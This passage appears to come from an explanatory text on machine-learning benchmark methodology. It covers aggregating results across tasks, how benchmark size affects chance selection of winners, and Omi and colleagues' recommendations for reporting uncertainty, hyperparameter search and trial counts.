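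Single-task results are noisy, and combining tasks is often the only way to learn anything from a practical number of runs. In Patterson and colleagues' simulations, the overall order of four algorithms was always right, while the order on individual tasks often changed from one simulated experiment to the next. Analysing 26 games separately also requires more tests, and it is easy to invent a reason why a method should help on a game where it was just lucky. Finally, someone choosing one default for a code library needs an overall judgement, and a stated average is easier to check than an impression from 26 learning curves.

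Larger benchmarks reduce chance selection. In Omi and colleagues' data, about 10% of random subsets with 25 datasets had a different winner from the full collection, less than half the rate for the smallest subsets. Part of that improvement is automatic, since 25 datasets are almost half of the 57 in the full collection. Only fixing the list of tasks before the runs start can prevent deliberate selection, however large the benchmark.

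Omi and colleagues recommend publishing a robust aggregate with its uncertainty, the results for every dataset, and separate results for important groups of datasets. They also ask researchers to report how they searched for hyperparameters and how many settings they tried. In continuous control, 25 to 50 trials per algorithm and dataset were enough to achieve most of the possible gain in score, but the ranking of the algorithms took more trials to settle. An experimenter who stops tuning when the scores level off may therefore misidentify the best algorithm, even if the agents perform well.
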